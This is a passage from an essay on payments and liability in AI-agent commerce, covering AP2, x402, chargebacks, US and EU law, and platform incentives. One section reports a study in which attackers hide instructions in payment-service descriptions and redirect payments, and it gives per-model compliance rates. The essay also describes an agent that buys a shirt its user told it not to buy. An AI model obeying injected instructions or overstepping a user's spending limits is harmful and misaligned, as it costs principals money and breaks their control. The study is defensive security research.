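The card networks have their own schemes. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol aims to secure communication between merchants and agents, according to FStech's *Banks, bots and buying*. Visa also requires companies that provide agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the user's limits and keep records, according to the law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). Stripe and OpenAI have developed another standard, the Agentic Commerce Protocol. Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar* divides the subject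 into authorisation, duty of loyalty and evaluation. These schemes deal mainly with authorisation.

### Paying

When the firm pays by card, its bank approves the charge and the seller receives the money later. The firm has about 120 days to dispute the payment under Visa's and Mastercard's rules, according to ATXP's *Agent Payment Dispute Resolution*. If the bank accepts the complaint, it credits the firm provisionally and asks for the money back from the seller, a reversal called a chargeback. The seller can reply with evidence.

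The main alternative for agents is x402, named after "402 Payment Required", a web status code that went almost unused for decades. The buying agent requests a file, and the seller's server replies with a price and a blockchain address. The agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a digital token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar. The server verifies the payment and delivers the file, often within seconds. Because x402 avoids the fixed fees on card payments, it suits purchases worth a few cents.

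AP2 works with both cards and stablecoins, so a stablecoin buyer can have the same mandates as a card buyer. However, there is no bank to reverse the stablecoin payment if the records support the buyer.

| Step | What the records prove | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed agent card | who published the listing | whether the agent can do what it lists |
| Open mandates | the items, sellers and price limits the principal approved | whether those items are any good |
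| Signed order and closed mandates | what the seller offered and the agent accepted | whether the goods match the order |
| Card payment | that the bank approved this charge | whether the goods match the order |
| x402 payment | that the wallet's key approved this amount for this address | who owns the address, and whether the goods match |

### Good records and unsettled disputes

In Stuff's *An AI agent spent your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel, who teaches AI at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

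Luitel proposes that every request include a reference number for the task, tied to a signed version of the user's limits. The retailer would check those limits before taking payment. AP2 already does some of this, but he points out that it doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep their evidence. Both questions are out of scope under the AP2 specification.

New rules may fill only part of the gap. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep real-time records, but would not expressly require records that can be linked across companies. A draft plan from NIST, the US standards agency, covers agents inside organisations first and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later.

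A dispute over a lemon is harder than the one over the shirt. In the property firm's case, every record would show that the owner authorised the purchase and that the agent stayed within her limits. The firm's only complaint is that the rents are wrong. This proof of authorisation may even weaken the firm's position, because it can no longer plausibly claim that it never approved the payment. It has to show that the goods differ from the description, so a vague description protects the seller.

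### Paying the wrong party

A buying agent can also choose a good seller and then pay somebody else. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), by a researcher at Ariel University in Israel, examines AP2's sample software and two platforms for agent commerce. It lists 33 weaknesses, 14 of them in AP2 version 0.2.0. Several occur because the software accepts an address or payment details without checking that they belong to the party the buyer chose.

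A better language model doesn't fix such faults, because they lie in the surrounding software. Antipov (2026) reports in *Ваш ИИ-агент может перевести деньги не туда*, a Russian news article on the study, that 11 of the 14 AP2 weaknesses either affect other versions of the software or follow from the protocol itself. In tests, attacks on the software worked every time unless they depended on exact timing.

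Some models are more likely than others to follow instructions that an attacker hides in the description of a payment service. In 1,440 trials, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash always followed them, and GPT-4o did so 68% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku never did, so resistance doesn't depend only on a model's size.

The AP2 findings come mostly from working through the sample code, and don't show that anyone has stolen money through a live AP2 payment. The faults also look fixable. The researcher's own protective layer, which checks signatures and ties payment addresses to verified parties, stopped four of the five classes of software attack tested against it. Until platforms adopt something similar, honest sellers are also at risk, because a buyer whose money went to a stranger sees only that the dataset never came and may give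 the seller a bad rating.

### Who bears the loss in US law

Goodwin considers the rules between customers and banks largely settled in the United States, and they vary with the method of payment:

- For debit cards and bank transfers, Regulation E presumes that a consumer who gave an agent their credentials authorised its payments, even if it went beyond its instructions.
- For credit cards, Regulation Z asks whether the agent had actual, implied or apparent authority, which probably covers an agent that exceeds its limits. But consumers can also dispute goods that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed.
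- For commercial payment orders and wire transfers, state law generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed and reasonable security procedure, even if nobody authorised the payment.

Only the credit card rule deals with the quality of the goods. It may not cover the property firm, because these consumer protections mostly don't extend to businesses. Without that protection, the firm would have to rely on the card network's own rules or sue the seller.

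Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, argues that purchases by agents could dramatically increase what banks owe under Regulation E. Banks seem to want more certainty. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, in force since November 24, 2026, allows the bank to treat requests from a third-party AI tool as the customer's own and to block some tools altogether. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, reports that several other large US banks have also tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants. Consumers can't sign away their rights under Regulation E, so these terms matter most where the law is unclear.

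The broker Robinhood requires customers of its agentic accounts to assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. In return, they get a separate account, hard spending limits and a button that shuts the agent off.

If the agent exceeds its authority, the principal may have a claim against the agent's provider. Goodwin expects courts to decide such cases one by one. An agent might book a connecting flight that meets every instruction but leaves only an hour to clear customs and check in bags again. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an implied condition. A buyer could make a similar argument about worthless data, although the provider would reply that the seller had deceived its agent too. According to Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, how courts will apply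 product liability, consumer protection and agency law to AI is an open question.

### Who bears the loss in EU law

EU law has no general rule for purchases by AI agents either, but its ordinary consumer rules cover quality more fully. Under the 2019 directive on digital content, a trader whose dataset doesn't match the contract must fix it, reduce the price or refund the consumer. If the fault appears within a year, the trader must prove that the dataset was sound when supplied. That could raise *k* considerably, if the consumer notices the fault and can find the trader.

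Consumers can also cancel most online purchases within 14 days. For digital content, they lose that right once delivery starts, if they expressly agreed to delivery within that period and acknowledged that they would lose the right. It is unclear whether a consumer has consented when an agent ticks the consent box for them.

Banks in the EU must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. Under the current payments directive, a record that somebody used the customer's credentials doesn't necessarily prove consent by itself, so customers start from a better position than under Regulation E. A signed AP2 mandate would be much stronger evidence against the customer than such a record.

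The same directive lets payers reclaim some card payments within eight weeks if they did not authorise an exact amount and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. An open mandate sets only a range, but the agent later signs for an exact amount, and a bank could argue that this counts as the customer's own authorisation.

### How chargebacks change a lemons market

In the two-quality market, again with a fifth of the items bad, letting buyers reverse payments can shift the loss from the buyer to the deceiver. A cheated buyer who wins a chargeback gets the price back and gives up the item, and the deceiver doesn't recover the 100 that the item cost.

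| Cheated buyers who get their money back | Most a buyer will pay | Deceiver's profit per sale | Share of bad items at which good sellers leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as with most stablecoin payments | 840 | 740 | 25% |
| 1 in 10 | 853 | 668 | 27% |
| 1 in 2 | 911 | 356 | 40% |
| 9 in 10 | 980 | −2 | 77% |

When chargebacks usually succeed, deception is unprofitable and good sellers stay, even in a market where most sellers are bad. But for credence goods, where perhaps one cheated buyer in ten could prove they were cheated, paying by card is barely better than paying in stablecoins.

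The deceiver's loss in the last row also depends on somebody being able to collect the refund. If a seller paid by card has vanished, its payment processor usually has to pay. Processors therefore check merchants before accepting them, hold back some of their money and drop those with too many chargebacks. A seller paid in stablecoins needs only a wallet, and no processor has to cover its refunds. Some issuers can freeze stolen tokens, but they don't settle complaints about quality. A buyer can add escrow, but must first find a third party that both sides trust.

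Refunds make buyers less careful. Suppose a test before purchase would catch 80% of bad items. At the prices in the table, it would save a stablecoin buyer about 102 per purchase, but a buyer who wins nine chargebacks in ten only about 12. A buying agent would sensibly pay 50 for the test in the first case and skip it in the second. Skipping the test matters little if dishonest sellers bear the cost of refunds, but they may cheat many buyers with untested goods before the first chargeback arrives.

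Chargebacks also help dishonest buyers. Goodwin expects that some people who dislike their agent's choice will describe it as a failure of delivery, and the merchant will bear the loss. At a price of 980, an honest seller earns 180 per item and can absorb false chargebacks on about 18% of sales before losing money. At 853, the limit is about 6%. Sellers of credence goods, such as security audits, have the least protection because banks struggle to tell true complaints from false ones.

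Agents could increase both genuine and false complaints. Visa's *AI agents and security* describes dispute processes that start automatically when a purchase fails to meet its conditions. This would help a buyer who receives an empty file and might otherwise not bother to complain. It would also make false disputes easier to file, unless banks or platforms penalised customers whose complaints kept failing.

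### The banks' warning

Six banks warned in September 2026 that AI shopping agents could increase fraud (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*). They included NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB and Capital One. The banks worried that agents might steer users towards payment methods with weaker consumer protection (金融界, 2026, *美银等多家银行警告：“AI 代购”或增加诈骗、欺诈和数据隐私泄露风险*). They also worried about agents entering card details directly into shopping sites, and noted that consumers don't know whom to turn to when something goes wrong.

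Banks earn money from cards and could lose business to stablecoins, so they have an interest in this argument, but it is consistent with the figures in the table. A deceiver in the table makes 740 from a stablecoin buyer and nothing from a card buyer who can usually get a refund, so it could offer a large discount for paying in stablecoins. A buying agent told to find the lowest price might accept.

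A seller's willingness to take cards could therefore signal quality, much like a warrant. If buyers paid 1,000 to sellers who take cards and assumed the worst about the rest, deceivers would gain nothing by taking cards once nine in ten cheated buyers got their money back. The signal is imperfect because honest sellers may also refuse cards to avoid fees and false chargebacks. When a purchase is only a few cents, a refusal is almost no evidence of the seller's quality.

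The banks' proposals include disclosing when an agent takes part in a purchase, making its decisions more transparent and letting consumers and merchants choose freely between services. These measures would make disputes easier to investigate but would not settle who bears the loss.

Whoever bears the losses has the strongest reason to prevent them. Zeltser counts four earlier occasions when liability pushed banks towards securing their customers' devices, for example by checking how a person types, and expects a fifth with AI agents. Digital Transactions (2026) draws a similar lesson from payments that customers were tricked into approving, including through Zelle in the US. Public pressure shifted some of the responsibility from customers to banks. The current terms on AI agents shift responsibility towards customers, which gives banks less reason to look for deceptive sellers.

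### The case for a curated platform

A platform that admits, ranks and expels sellers can provide much of what the payment protocols lack. Its biggest advantage is probably pooled data. In the earlier example, a deceiver made ten sales before the first proven complaint and earned 6,350. If it sold on five marketplaces that didn't share complaints, it could make ten sales on each and earn 31,750. One platform with all the buyers would stop it after its first ten sales.

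Pooled data also exposes dishonest buyers. An independent seller may deal with each buyer only once, so it can't know that a buyer's agent disputes every purchase. A platform can see the pattern and stop giving that buyer refunds. Because it handles the money, it can also deduct refunds from sellers' future payouts.

All of this gives the platform power over its users. In an open market where a fifth of the items are bad, a good seller earns 40 per sale. If a platform removed every bad item, buyers would pay 1,000, and the platform could charge the good seller up to 160 per sale before the seller would earn more on the open market. If good sellers had already left the open market, the platform could charge up to 200, the whole gain from trade. The platform therefore earns more when sellers' alternatives are worse, and has little reason to let them take their ratings elsewhere.

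A platform may also tolerate some fraud. Suppose it has 80 good sellers and charges a fixed 100 per sale. At that fee, good sellers stay until an eighth of the items are bad, so the platform can admit 11 bad sellers and collect an extra 1,100 in fees without losing a good one. If it instead removed all the bad sellers and raised the fee to 200, it would collect 16,000 rather than 9,100. Platforms are thus most likely to tolerate profitable fraud when they can't easily change their fees, or when finding deceivers costs more than it earns. Amazon's slowness in deleting bought reviews may be an example, though it could equally be because they are hard to spot.

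The platform may favour its own sellers or those who pay for placement. LaMontagne's *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, an account of the work by Shahidi and colleagues, describes two kinds of agent. The platform lends its users a "bowling-shoe" agent, as a bowling alley lends shoes. This agent is convenient but may never show a competitor's better product. A "bring-your-own" agent works for its user across many platforms.

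A platform's favouritism could affect the whole market. Hadfield and Koh point out that agents' mistakes do little harm to prices when they are independent, because they cancel out, but do more harm when agents systematically favour particular marketplaces. If millions of buyers used one platform's agent, the sellers it favoured would get orders that should have gone to sellers with better goods.

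### The case for an open network

On an open network, a seller expelled from one marketplace can still reach buyers, and a buyer can use an agent that has no stake in the sale. Small sellers can start without anyone's permission, and competition limits what any marketplace can charge. But someone still has to keep deceivers out. Nobody does this for the ERC-8004 registries, which are full of placeholder agents and ratings that are easy to produce, so buyers can learn little from them.

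Platforms can also refuse access to outside agents. LaMontagne reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon after Amazon alleged that the agent had entered its site without permission. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing which software is using its site, but the power to block agents would also let a platform exclude buying agents that compare its prices with a rival's.

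It isn't clear that AI companies will become the dominant platforms. OpenAI launched a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, with sellers from Etsy and Shopify. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* explains that completing the payment gives a company valuable information about which of its recommendations led to a sale. OpenAI has since scaled back the checkout and sends many purchases to merchants' own apps. An analyst quoted in American Banker's *Amex tries to 'grease the skids' for agentic commerce* blames a lack of trust and inconsistent product data.

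Open protocols and curation can also work together. AP2 lets a principal restrict an agent to a list of approved sellers. A consumer group, trade association or insurer could maintain such a list, and principals could switch to another list if its standards became lax. No single company would control both the list and the market. The list's maintainer would still have to pay for checking sellers, and charging the sellers would create the same conflict of interest that TRUSTe had.
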